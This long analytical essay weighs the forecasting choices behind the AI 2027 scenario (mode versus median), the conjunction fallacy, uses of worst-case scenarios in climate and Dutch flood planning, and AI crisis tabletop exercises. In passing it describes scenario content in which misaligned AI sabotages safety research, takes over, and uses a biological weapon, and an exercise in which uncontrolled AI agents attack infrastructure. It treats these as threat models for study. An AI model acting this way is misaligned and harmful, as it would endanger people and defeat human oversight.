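| 2030 | 8% | 56% |
| Later years | 44%, thinly spread | 100% |

The mode is 2027, because no other year has as much as 18%. The median is 2030, because the running total passes 50% during that year. The chance that the milestone has *not* arrived by the end of 2027 is 100% − 23%, or 77%. A forecaster with these beliefs can therefore consistently call 2027 the most likely year and bet heavily against the milestone arriving by then.

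Forecasts of when a new technology will arrive often have this shape, which statisticians call right-skewed. The technology can't arrive in the past, so it could be only a few years early, but it could be decades late. When AI 2027 came out, for example, the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold both showed a peak at or near the end of 2027 and a median in 2031, according to *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI.

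Unlike the median, the mode can depend on how we divide up time, even when the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. If we group the years above into pairs, 2026 and 2027 together have 23%, while 2028 and 2029 have 25%. The most likely two-year period is then 2028–29, which does not include the most likely single year.

The median year can shift after a very small change of mind. If our forecaster moved 3 percentage points of probability from the distant future to 2029, the total by the end of that year would be 51%, and the median would fall in 2029 instead of 2030. A one-year shift in someone's median may therefore reflect a large change in their forecast or a tiny one.

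In the interview, Lifland raised another difficulty with using the mode to write a story. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. In any given month, most likely none happens, so a story that always takes the most likely next step will contain no such events. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, however, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97^33, or about 63% (if the months are independent), so that story would be unrealistically calm. Lifland said the team tried to avoid this, though he now thinks they should perhaps have included more surprises. "Best guess" therefore cannot mean the most probable event at every point.

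### What the authors expected in April 2025

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the fullest account of their views, including medians for the two authors who published the most forecasts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

| | Superhuman coder | AGI |
|---|---|---|
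| Date in the story | March 2027 | 2027 |
| Medians from two versions of the team's model | 2027 and 2028 | |
| Lifland's median | 2030 | 2031 |
| Kokotajlo's median | | 2028 |

Lifland's own median was later than the model's because he allowed for errors and omissions in the model, and because other ways of thinking about the question pointed to later dates. Scott Alexander rewrote the team's drafts to make them more engaging. In *Introducing AI 2027*, posted on his blog Astral Codex Ten on the day of publication, he said that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode and that the other team members, including himself, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

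Whether 2027 was every forecaster's modal year is less clear. The authors say on the website that all the forecasters placed it among the most likely years for a superhuman coder. Lifland said in 2026 that basically all the team had seen it as one of the most likely years, or close to the modal one. That is slightly weaker than saying it was each person's modal year.

Max Harms, who was not part of the project, wrote in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that almost nobody connected with it seemed to expect things to go as fast as the story depicted. A commenter replied that they did not expect that pace either. The commenter's median for AGI was in the second half of 2028, but they thought the story's progression of AI capabilities was close to the most likely course.

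Alexander suggested thinking of AI 2027 as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like", meaning that there was about an 80% chance of things going more slowly. A scenario can fit this description and also be a best guess. In the invented distribution, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 77% chance that the milestone arrives later. Alexander's description is much more useful for planning because it includes a rough probability.

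### Why the story stayed in 2027

When the team began its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027, as it had been since late 2022. In February 2025, about two months before publication, he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between succeeding on AI tests and doing real work.

AI 2027 could have set the whole story a year later. Alexander wrote that the team kept 2027 because it was still the year Kokotajlo considered most likely "and because it would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo has since given much the same explanation, saying that rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of time without really changing the story's implications. He says they would have done it if their modelling had made 2027 implausible.

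The date reflected Kokotajlo's views because he led the project. Lifland has said that giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee, and that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, not a blend. Lifland found 2027 plausible enough that he was happy to help, but he has also said it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between their two medians, around 2029 or 2030.

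The change in Kokotajlo's median from 2027 to 2028 was small compared with how much these forecasters' views had moved before. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022 and 2038 at the start of 2024. A one-year change seems a poor reason to discard a draft. But the story differed from Lifland's median by about four years, which is harder to dismiss as a matter of convenience.

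### Whether the choice of year misled people

Critics have argued that AI 2027 was misleading because it set its story in the year its authors thought most likely, although their median forecasts were 2028 and 2031. Most people who hear the title will assume that the authors expect the events in 2027. If the year passes quietly, they may dismiss both the authors and the wider warning. A date of 2029 or 2030 would have been closer to what the team believed.

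Lifland replied that choosing the mode seems fine to him as long as it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. In the invented distribution, 2027 runs from the 5th percentile to the 23rd, so only the later part of the year is within that range. Alexander's description puts the story at about the 20th percentile, just inside it. The range is generous, since an author could meet the condition while believing there was an 85% chance that the story was too early. Most of the protection against misleading people therefore has to come from Lifland's other condition, openness.

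The choice between the mode and the median also depends on what the date is for. The mode has the best chance of being the exact year. In the example, a story set in 2027 has an 18% chance of getting the year right, compared with 8% for one set in the median year, 2030. The median gives the smallest average error in years. It is also about as likely to be too early as too late, whereas the mode of this distribution is much more likely to be too early. Governments and companies mostly need to know how long they have to prepare, so the median, or preferably the whole distribution, is more useful to them.

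Another defence of 2027 is that a story describes events going as expected, while a median allows for delays that nobody can foresee in detail. Someone might estimate six months for a project but list only four months of work, because the other two are for whatever goes wrong. This explains well why detailed stories tend to run early, but it is a weaker justification for the date, since people know that some delays will occur. Readers should be told that a story without delays shows what happens if little goes wrong.

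The title made the difficulty worse. A footnote can qualify a sentence on a web page, but it does not follow a title into a newspaper headline or a conversation. The team ran a survey to choose the name, after discussions that convinced Kokotajlo that it should be short and contain "27". His own first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after "What 2026 Looks Like", the scenario he had published in 2021. In hindsight he thinks that only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. (The web address proposed with that one also contained the year.)

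The title "AI 2027" could mislead a reader in 2025 who took it as a statement of what the authors expected. Some sympathetic readers think the title hardly matters. They argue that nobody will hold the year against the authors if AI has advanced enormously by the end of 2027, and that calling the story "AI 2029" would not have spared them criticism if it has not. They may be right about the authors' reputation.

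### The notice of November 2025

The authors added their notice about the mode and the medians to the foreword on 22 November 2025, "to prevent misunderstandings". They also said there that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built. They described their medians only as "somewhat longer", linked those two words to a tutorial on right-skewed histograms, and also linked to their latest forecasts.

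Before the notice appeared, the website's first footnote already gave the median arrival date as somewhat later than in the story, which depicted "something like our mode". Climateer Invest's *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), a blog post that reproduces the foreword as it stood on 3 May 2025, has the footnote mark at the end of the sentence about a best guess, but not the notice. Alexander had also subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The claim that the authors invented the distinction between mode and median after their forecast had started to look too early is therefore false.

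The main text of the original foreword did not mention that the authors' medians fell after 2027. This was in a footnote, which the PDF preface omits. One critic found the footnote very small and easy to miss. Kokotajlo told the critic that the team had moved it up to the title to make it more prominent, and conceded that they could have put it in the main text. The AI Futures Project says, correctly, that it emphasised its uncertainty several times in AI 2027, but admits that it did not report the old medians "very prominently".

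Even with the notice, the foreword omits the figures a reader most needs. "Somewhat longer" means one year longer for Kokotajlo and about four for Lifland. The foreword also doesn't give the probability the authors assigned to 2027. The most likely year could have a probability of 15% or 45%, and a government would have good reason to prepare very differently in the two cases.

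## Why detailed stories seem more likely than they are

The full story in *AI 2027* has to be less likely than superhuman AI arriving in 2027, because the story also includes many other events. For example, China steals a model, an employee leaks a memo, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. Details like these help readers picture the story, but any of them could turn out to be wrong. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people often judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily, even if the details that help them picture it make it less likely.

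### The conjunction rule

A conjunction is a claim that two or more things will all happen. It can't be more probable than any one of them:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every future in which an earthquake causes a flood is a future with a flood, but some floods have other causes. Adding the earthquake to a prediction of a flood therefore cannot make the prediction more likely. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) points out that this rule holds whether or not the two events are related.

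For a story with several steps, the exact probability is a product:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × …

The product falls quickly as the story gets longer:

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

For a ten-step story to be more likely than not, its steps need to average more than about 93% each.

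In the formula, "given" means that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Someone asked how likely officials are to vote in 2027 on slowing down an AI company might say 2%. The same person might say 50% after supposing that the company's AI had sabotaged safety research and that a newspaper had published a leaked memo about it. (Both figures are invented.) The right number for the formula is 50%, because the probabilities of the earlier steps already account for how unlikely the sabotage and the leak were, and using 2% would count that twice.

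Ignoring the connections between steps can change the answer severalfold. If ten events each have an 80% chance taken separately, the chance of all ten is 11% only if they are independent. It is 80% if they always happen together or not at all, and it can be zero if they get in each other's way. The steps of a story often share a cause, which makes them more likely to happen together. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each of ten otherwise unrelated events has a 95% chance if it is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each event still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is

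0.5 × 0.95^10 + 0.5 × 0.65^10 ≈ 31%

which is almost three times the figure for independent events.

The estimated chance of a story can also depend on how many steps an analyst divides it into, although it shouldn't. An analyst who splits a step with an 80% chance into four equally likely smaller steps should give each about 95%. Giving each 80% instead, because that feels generous, lowers the estimate for the original step to 41%. Repeating this mistake over enough steps can make almost any future look impossible.

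### Experiments on conjunctions

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people follow the rule, using dozens of problems and more than 3,000 subjects. In the best-known problem, they described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of these, 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

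People who knew the subject made this error too. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians to rank, by likelihood, the symptoms a patient might have in cases such as a blood clot in the lung. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such patients, while shortness of breath is typical. Across five cases, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

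The experiments most relevant to scenarios concerned forecasts. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the probability of various events in 1983. Some students judged an outcome alone, and others judged the same outcome with a possible cause. That July they did the same with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of these were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. The average estimates (geometric means) were:

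| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

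The forecasters rated the invasion and the suspension of diplomatic relations together as more than three times as likely as the suspension alone. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each person saw only one version, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion".

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely the two are to occur together. The first probability is higher, and it raises people's estimate of the second. Two problems about a health survey support this explanation. In one, 58% of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. In the other, the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, and only 29% of 90 students made the corresponding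 mistake. Details therefore seem to mislead people most when they help explain the outcome, as the details in a well-written scenario usually do.

Some psychologists have objected that people may take "probable" to mean something closer to "plausible", which would make many of these answers sensible. Tversky and Kahneman had partly tested this with a bet that did not mention probability. Students could win $25 if a sequence they picked came up on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 playing for real money, 65% picked a sequence that could come up only if a shorter one on the list did too. They seem to have picked it because it had more green and looked more typical of the die.

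However, the wording of the question made a large difference. In another version of the health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. The share making this error fell to 25% when students were asked how many men out of 100 fit each description, and to 11% when they also had to estimate how many were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman also acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't show how often people make such errors in ordinary life.

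It is also unclear which of the two estimates was wrong. The students who gave the flood 2.2% may have forgotten about earthquakes. If so, the longer description reminded others of a real danger, and the mistake was to underestimate the chance of any flood. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. A reader who becomes more worried about AI after reading *AI 2027* could be making the error they describe or noticing a possibility for the first time.

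### Imagining an event

In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues gave people case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done something, such as commit suicide. The participants knew the event was hypothetical, but after explaining it, they thought it more likely.

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely even when people don't explain it. Before the 1976 American election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, a prestigious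 end-of-season match. In both experiments, students who also explained the event made similar predictions to those who only imagined it. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely when it comes to mind more easily.

The football experiment also found that imagining a good season did not change the students' predictions of how many games the team would win. Imagining something may affect people's sense of whether a striking event will happen more than their estimate of a number. If that is true of AI as well, a story could convince readers that superhuman AI is coming without changing when they expect it.

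Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported in 1982 that people thought events such as being arrested or winning a contest were more likely to happen to them after imagining them. In *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (2023), Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau found that imagining an uncertain personal event several times strengthens people's belief that it will happen. But they describe such beliefs as depending largely on how well the event fits what people know about their own lives, and also on the ease and quality of the imagining. Few readers have comparable knowledge about superhuman AI, so a vivid story about it might influence their expectations more than a vivid story about their own careers would.

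How easily people can imagine an event may affect how likely they think it is, especially when the event is improbable. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors considered a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. The results suggested that jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

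### Giving scenarios to forecasters

Experiments disagree on whether reading a scenario makes people more confident in their forecasts. *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* reports an experiment in which 186 people read zero, one or two scenarios about how a quantity might change, then forecast it over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and those who read conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. The number and type of scenarios did affect how uncertain people were about the quantity itself, which the researchers treated as separate from confidence. Someone can give a wide range of possible values and still be very sure the range is right.

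However, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) found no overall rise or fall in confidence in three field experiments. In these experiments, experts used several scenarios to judge long-range investments in their own field. Their judgement of an investment changed according to how well it did in the scenario they were considering. Scenario planners hope for this, since the experts were working out the consequences of each future. It also means that the experts' view of an investment could depend on which scenarios someone chose to show them.

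Giving people both an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario can make their forecasts worse. Planners often include both so that neither dominates. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal gave some participants only past data on demand for a product, and gave others the same data plus one scenario of each kind. Those given scenarios made less accurate forecasts and worse decisions about how much to produce. They seem to have concentrated on whichever scenario matched the latest figure, such as the optimistic one when demand had just been above average.

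*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, by Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, reports two further experiments in which people forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming that a best or worst case came about. The forecast for the worst case should not depend on whether someone has also read the best case, because the two describe different futures. But people who had seen both made more extreme forecasts. A similar effect could make RCP8.5 look worse beside RCP2.6 than it would alone, though that would change what people think the pathway involves, not how likely they think it is.

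None of these experiments used a climate pathway or a story about AI, and most of their scenarios were much shorter than *AI 2027*. Greater length could make a story more persuasive by adding causal detail, or less persuasive by giving sceptical readers more to object to. The experiments therefore give good reason to suspect that *AI 2027* seems more likely to its readers than it is, but we can't use them to estimate by how much.

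AI 2027 is written as a story partly because stories have this effect. Eli Lifland told AXRP that a scenario is a good way to reach a wide audience because it "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That is a legitimate reason to write one, since people often ignore abstract arguments about things that matter. But the feeling is not evidence that the events will happen, and the experiments suggest that many readers will treat it as evidence.

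### The argument over detail in AI 2027

One objection, based on the conjunction rule, is that *AI 2027* comes true only if every step happens as described, and a long chain of uncertain steps has a very low probability. *Conjunction Fallacy* makes this point about futurists in general, and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds.

The authors' own figures show that the exact story is unlikely. The race ending as written can't be more likely than the AI having the goals described there, a chance Lifland recalled as 10% or 20%. Scott Alexander compared AI 2027 to an 80th percentile fast scenario, which implies about a 20% chance of events moving at least as quickly. If the goals don't depend on the speed, the chance of both is between 2% and 4%, without counting the theft, the vote or the biological weapon.

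Lifland does not dispute this. He said that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones are useful even when each is unlikely. AI 2027 was meant to follow the most likely course on the main points, such as whether the AI is misaligned and how far governments get involved, and it fills in the rest with details its authors knew were improbable. The serious disagreement is therefore about what the low probability of the exact story implies for the main points.

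The low probability of a detailed story implies very little about the probability of its outcome if many different stories lead to the same outcome. If thirty stories exclude one another and each has a 1% chance, their shared outcome is 30% likely, even though each story is very unlikely. Lifland regards an AI takeover as "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that are running everything. The biological weapon in AI 2027 is then only one way they could remove people.

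An example with invented numbers shows how much this reply establishes. Suppose a takeover requires three things: AI surpasses people at nearly everything, its goals differ from ours, and people let it run most of the economy and government. Suppose also that the first has a 60% chance, and that each of the others has a 60% chance if those before it happen.

| Claim | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
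| All three conditions hold | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 22% |
| They hold, and AI takes over in some way | 0.216 × 0.95 | 21% |
| They hold, and AI takes over with a biological weapon in 2030 | 0.216 × 0.05 | 1% |

A critic who finds the weapon far-fetched has a good argument against the 1% but not against the 21%. If the takeover is overdetermined, only its last step is nearly certain. Every route still depends on the same three earlier conditions, and if any of them fails, all the routes fail. A reader who gave each condition 30% would therefore put the takeover below 3%, however many routes there were. Critics of RCP8.5 concentrated on coal for a similar reason, since both routes to the pathway's forcing needed coal.

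Defenders of *AI 2027* also need to show that there are many other routes to the same outcome, because a single story, however well constructed, is evidence for only one. One sympathetic reader suggested an alternative for a small part of the plot. He doubted that China would have stolen Agent-2 by February 2027, but thought it might have started to nationalise its AI companies by then, and that American intelligence would notice and the reaction would be much the same. If many of the story's events have substitutes like this, the broader story is much more likely than the exact one.

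Tversky and Kahneman also argue that people tend to overestimate the chance of an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, and underestimate the chance of one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. Readers of *AI 2027* might therefore underestimate the chance of a takeover by some route the story doesn't mention. They might also underestimate the chance of delay, since a war, a shortage of chips, a new law or a technical problem could each hold up the timetable.

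Another reply is that any equally detailed alternative is improbable too. For example, there is only a tiny chance that a particular company runs out of money in March 2027, investors panic in May and AI research slows down by the autumn. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland, observed that however the world turns out, many specific things will happen that were unlikely beforehand. Pointing out that one detailed future is improbable therefore does not support another.

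This argument works well against someone who offers a rival story, but most sceptics make a broad claim instead, such as "AI will take much longer than this". That claim covers an enormous number of detailed futures, which together can easily be more likely than all the fast ones combined. A fair comparison uses claims at the same level of detail, so "much longer than this" should be compared with "about this fast", not with a story that includes the leaked memo and the committee vote.

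### What detail is good for

Detail also makes a forecast more useful and easier to check. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation is less likely to be right than one of 3% to 12%, but it may be more valuable because it is more informative. They describe a good forecast as a compromise between a single number, which is sure to be wrong, and a range too wide to be of much use. Lifland hoped *AI 2027* would have a related benefit by letting other people point to a particular event, say whether they thought it would happen, and build from there.

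This affects how people should judge the story afterwards. If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten details an 80% chance, about eight should come true on average, whether or not the details are connected. If they are independent, the chance that all ten come true is only 11%, so people who treat a single error as a refutation would reject this forecaster about nine times out of ten. Checking whether the number of misses is reasonable requires a probability for each detail, and *AI 2027* gives none for most of its plot. Without them, any miss can be dismissed as a detail that was never meant seriously.

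Writing a scenario out in full can reveal problems that a summary would hide. The team tried for some time to write a hopeful ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than two or three months. According to Lifland, they could not make it realistic because the international politics it required were too hard to believe. He considers this a valuable finding. The failure is some evidence that a long pause would be difficult, because the team had thought about the subject for over a year and wanted to find a way. But judging an outcome unlikely because it is hard to imagine is the same habit that Carroll found in his students. A few writers may have failed to think of an arrangement that diplomats would find ordinary.

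The conclusions that depend on only a few of the steps hold up best. An AI company deciding whether to protect its models from theft doesn't need to believe in the deal between the American and Chinese AIs, or in any date after the theft. By the conjunction rule, the theft is at least as likely as the whole story, and probably far more likely. A government deciding whether to prepare for superhuman AI by the end of 2027 also has to consider the date, and would have to estimate the probability of superhuman AI by then directly from evidence about how fast AI is improving.

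## What a worst-case scenario can be used for

A severe scenario can be useful to people who have no idea how likely it is. An engineer can work out whether a dyke would hold in a terrible storm without knowing how often such storms occur. An insurer who has to set a price for the same flood does need to know. People use severe scenarios in at least four ways, and only the last requires a numerical probability:

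| Use | Question | What the user must know about likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test | Would this plan survive? | That the case is possible |
| Studying a response | How does a system react to a strong push? | Nothing |
| Bounding a range | How far could things go? | That anything beyond the bound is very unlikely |
| Estimating expected harm | How much damage should we expect on average? | A probability for each scenario |

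Expected harm is the sum of each scenario's damage multiplied by its probability. A flood that would cost 1 billion euros adds 10 million to the total if its probability is 1%, and 200 million if it is 20%. Someone who knows only its cost can't tell whether the flood matters more than a smaller, more frequent one.

### Testing whether a plan survives

A stress test still needs some reason to think the case could happen, because every plan fails in some imaginable case. No port would survive a 50-metre rise in sea level this century, but port managers learn nothing useful from knowing that. A good reason might be a known mechanism, a precedent, or the absence of anything that would rule the case out.

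Only the parts of a worst-case scenario that affect the plan have to be possible. A hospital preparing for heatwaves needs to know how hot it could get, not how much coal was burned to cause the heat. If the temperatures in RCP8.5 could arise another way, the hospital can keep using them in a stress test, even though the designers of the new scenarios consider such high emissions implausible. A railway company could not use RCP8.5 to plan its coal shipments, because that plan depends on the coal use itself being possible.

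After a failed test, the managers still have to decide whether to make the repair. If it is cheap, they should probably just make it, but if it is expensive, they need at least a rough estimate of how likely the scenario is. It is easy to overlook that the decision can require a probability when the test did not, because both use the same scenario.

### Why climate modellers like a strong signal

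Climate modellers often use a severe scenario to learn how the climate responds to a strong push, or forcing. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium notes that strong forcing tests climate models better than moderate forcing does. The main difficulty with moderate forcing is that natural variation can hide a small change.

Suppose that rainfall in some region differs randomly by about 4% from one model run to the next, and that warming changes it by 2%. (These numbers are invented.) Averaging n independent runs shrinks the random part to 4% ÷ √n. For the change to be twice as large as the random part, modellers need

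n = (2 × 4% ÷ 2%)² = 16 runs

If stronger forcing changes rainfall by 4% rather than 2%, climate modelers need only 4 runs instead of 16 to detect the change. Doubling the signal cuts the computing work to a quarter, which matters a lot when a single run can take months.

Modellers can learn something true about the climate from an extreme scenario even if it never happens. Toxicologists similarly give rats much larger doses of a chemical than people receive. Both have to be careful when they scale the results down. If an ice sheet collapses only above 4 °C of warming, halving the loss found at 5 °C would greatly overestimate the loss at 2.5 °C.

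### High warming from lower emissions

The Consortium describes the dispute over RCP8.5 as partly between researchers who want scenarios to be "realistic" and others who want them to be "useful", meaning that they bracket what could happen. A useful bound still has to be reachable, since planners who work with an unreachable one will spend money on futures that can't occur. But planners can also make the range too narrow, most easily by considering only emissions.

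Hausfather ran each of the seven new ScenarioMIP scenarios through 841 versions of a simple climate model. The central estimates of warming in 2100 range from 1.6 °C in Very Low to 3.3 °C in High. Including uncertainty about the climate makes the range almost twice as wide, from 1.1 °C (the 5th percentile for Very Low) to 4.4 °C (the 95th percentile for High).

The High scenario has a 5–95% warming range of 2.6 to 4.4 °C, so if emissions followed it, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of more than 4.4 °C. That is close to the central estimate of 4.6 °C for SSP5-8.5, although the High scenario has half the carbon dioxide. Even in the Medium scenario, which continues current policies, Hausfather finds about a 3% chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2150.

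One reason is the uncertain sensitivity of the climate, which scientists measure as the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. In Hausfather's model versions this is 3 °C in the middle, with a 5–95% range of 2.0 to 5.1 °C. As a rough approximation,

eventual warming = sensitivity × (forcing ÷ forcing from doubled carbon dioxide)

A forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre with a sensitivity of 3 °C therefore leads to about the same warming as a forcing of 5.7 with a sensitivity of 4.5 °C. (The oceans take centuries to warm fully, so the warming in 2100 would be lower in both cases.)

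Strong carbon-cycle feedbacks can have a similar effect, because they make the concentration of carbon dioxide rise faster for the same emissions.

High warming is still less likely with lower emissions. About half of Hausfather's model versions exceed 4.6 °C in SSP5-8.5, compared with fewer than 5% in the High scenario. Warming of 4.6 °C can still be used as a stress test, but an estimate of expected harm has to include its lower probability.

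### Reporting results by level of warming

Researchers can avoid much of the argument about pathways by reporting what happens at a given level of warming. For example, they find the 20-year period in which a model run averages 3 °C of warming and report the heatwaves or harvests in that period. Other people can then work out when the world would reach 3 °C. Hausfather's central estimates put this in the 2080s for the High scenario and around 2110 for Medium. One study of harvests at 3 °C is therefore relevant to both.

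Many older studies remain useful because runs with RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 pass through 2 °C and 3 °C, and researchers can use those parts even if emissions never get as high as those scenarios assume. Hausfather and colleagues add that the IPCC now considers the risks *at a given level of warming* greater than before, in all five of its broad categories. They conclude that the damages in older high-end simulations "remain very much in play". That seems right for levels of warming that could still occur, though the chance of reaching the highest ones has fallen.

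The method works less well for anything that depends on how fast the world warms or how long it stays warm. Ice sheets and deep oceans respond slowly, so the sea would be higher after a century at 3 °C than when the world first reached that temperature. For a country such as the Netherlands, sea level is the method's most serious limitation. Damage also depends on how many people live in exposed areas and how rich they are, which the temperature doesn't determine.

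### Dutch flood defences and the cost of over-building

The Royal Netherlands Meteorological Institute (KNMI) published four national climate scenarios in 2023, based partly on SSP5-8.5. Each combines high or low emissions with a wetter or drier change in the Dutch climate. Klimaatadaptatie Nederland's *Klimaatscenario's*, a public guide to adaptation, describes the scenarios as corner points within which the country's climate will probably change. This is an example of bounding, because it involves a judgement about the whole range but gives no probability for any one corner.

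After the designers of the new global scenarios dropped SSP5-8.5 in April 2026, PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, concluded in *New Global Climate Scenarios* that Dutch planners could still use KNMI's national scenarios. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on the new global set, is on PBL's staff. The agency said that both the upper and lower bounds of KNMI's scenarios remain possible and that there was currently no reason to use others. It said the new High scenario was meant to explore the consequences "if everything goes wrong".

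Karremans (2026), the minister for infrastructure and water management, explained the reasoning in written answers to parliament that July, distinguishing emissions scenarios from climate scenarios. KNMI had said in 2023 that emissions as high as those of RCP8.5 were unlikely, but it kept them as a worst case because the effects of emissions on the Netherlands are uncertain. Lower emissions could also lead to its high climate scenario if the climate proved more sensitive, or carbon-cycle feedbacks stronger, than expected. Karremans said that the sea-level rise still mentioned on the government's website, 1.2 metres or even 2 metres by 2100, also remained possible.

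In follow-up questions, members of the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked what scientific literature supported the claim about feedbacks. They also asked whether KNMI was trying to show that high warming remained possible so that it could keep its high scenario. The claim about feedbacks is well supported, and Hausfather's results illustrate it. The suspicion about motives is harder to settle, but a version of it is reasonable, because an institute can nearly always defend an old worst case by saying that it is still possible. Institutes should therefore also say whether the case has become less likely, and by roughly how much.

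The main objection to planning for a severe scenario is the cost of building too much. Members of parliament asked whether the government could now make large cuts to the Delta Programme, which spends about 1.9 billion euros a year on flood protection and freshwater supply. Karremans said no, arguing that a low-lying country needs these defences even without climate change and that rising seas make the task larger. For instance, the Netherlands has to invest in pumping stations because water can't drain into the sea unaided as often as before.

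This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the programme has lost its purpose, but it helps less in deciding whether the budget should be 1.9 billion or 1.7 billion, because Karremans did not estimate how much of the spending depends on the high scenario. In separate questions, members of the Tweede Kamer had asked ministers to state, for every large climate or energy decision, whether the scenario behind it was a central reference or a stress test, and how that affected the estimated costs and benefits. Such a statement would make the over-building objection much easier to assess.

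Karremans did say that the right scenario depends on how long a structure will last and how easily people can adapt it later. An example with invented numbers shows why. A town can build a high dyke now for 100 million euros, or a low one for 60 million that it can raise later for another 60 million. If p is the probability that it will need the high dyke, the low one is cheaper on average when

60 + 60p < 100, or p < 67%

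If the town could not raise the low dyke and would have to replace it for 150 million, the low dyke would be the better choice only if p were below 27%. This calculation leaves out interest and assumes that the town sees the need in time. A severe scenario should therefore count for more in designing a tunnel or storm barrier that will stand for a century than in designing a dyke the town can easily raise. Often the best use of the scenario is to make sure the town can still raise the dyke later, for example by keeping the land behind it free of buildings.

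### Playing out AI crises

AI researchers and governments have used severe scenarios mostly in tabletop exercises. Players act as officials, company leaders or AI systems and decide what to do as a crisis develops.

The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. Each run lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers at the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise starts at the point *AI 2027* reaches in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The project chose this moment because it is the last in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Most runs end with the development of superintelligence. Cyberattacks occur in every run, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs have ended in a world war.

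These results all assume the opening situation, in which someone already has a superhuman coder, so they provide no evidence about whether anyone will have one by April 2027. We also can't treat the share of games that end in war as the probability of war, because the same organisation wrote the rules and ran many of the games, and players who know how AI 2027 ends may act out what they expect. The finding about cyberattacks is probably the most useful, because a company can improve its security without knowing which of the other outcomes is most likely.

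Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, give a more detailed account of an exercise at RAND. They ran a scenario called "Robot Insurgency" four times, starting in spring 2025, with about 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former US government officials. The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were taking over factories.

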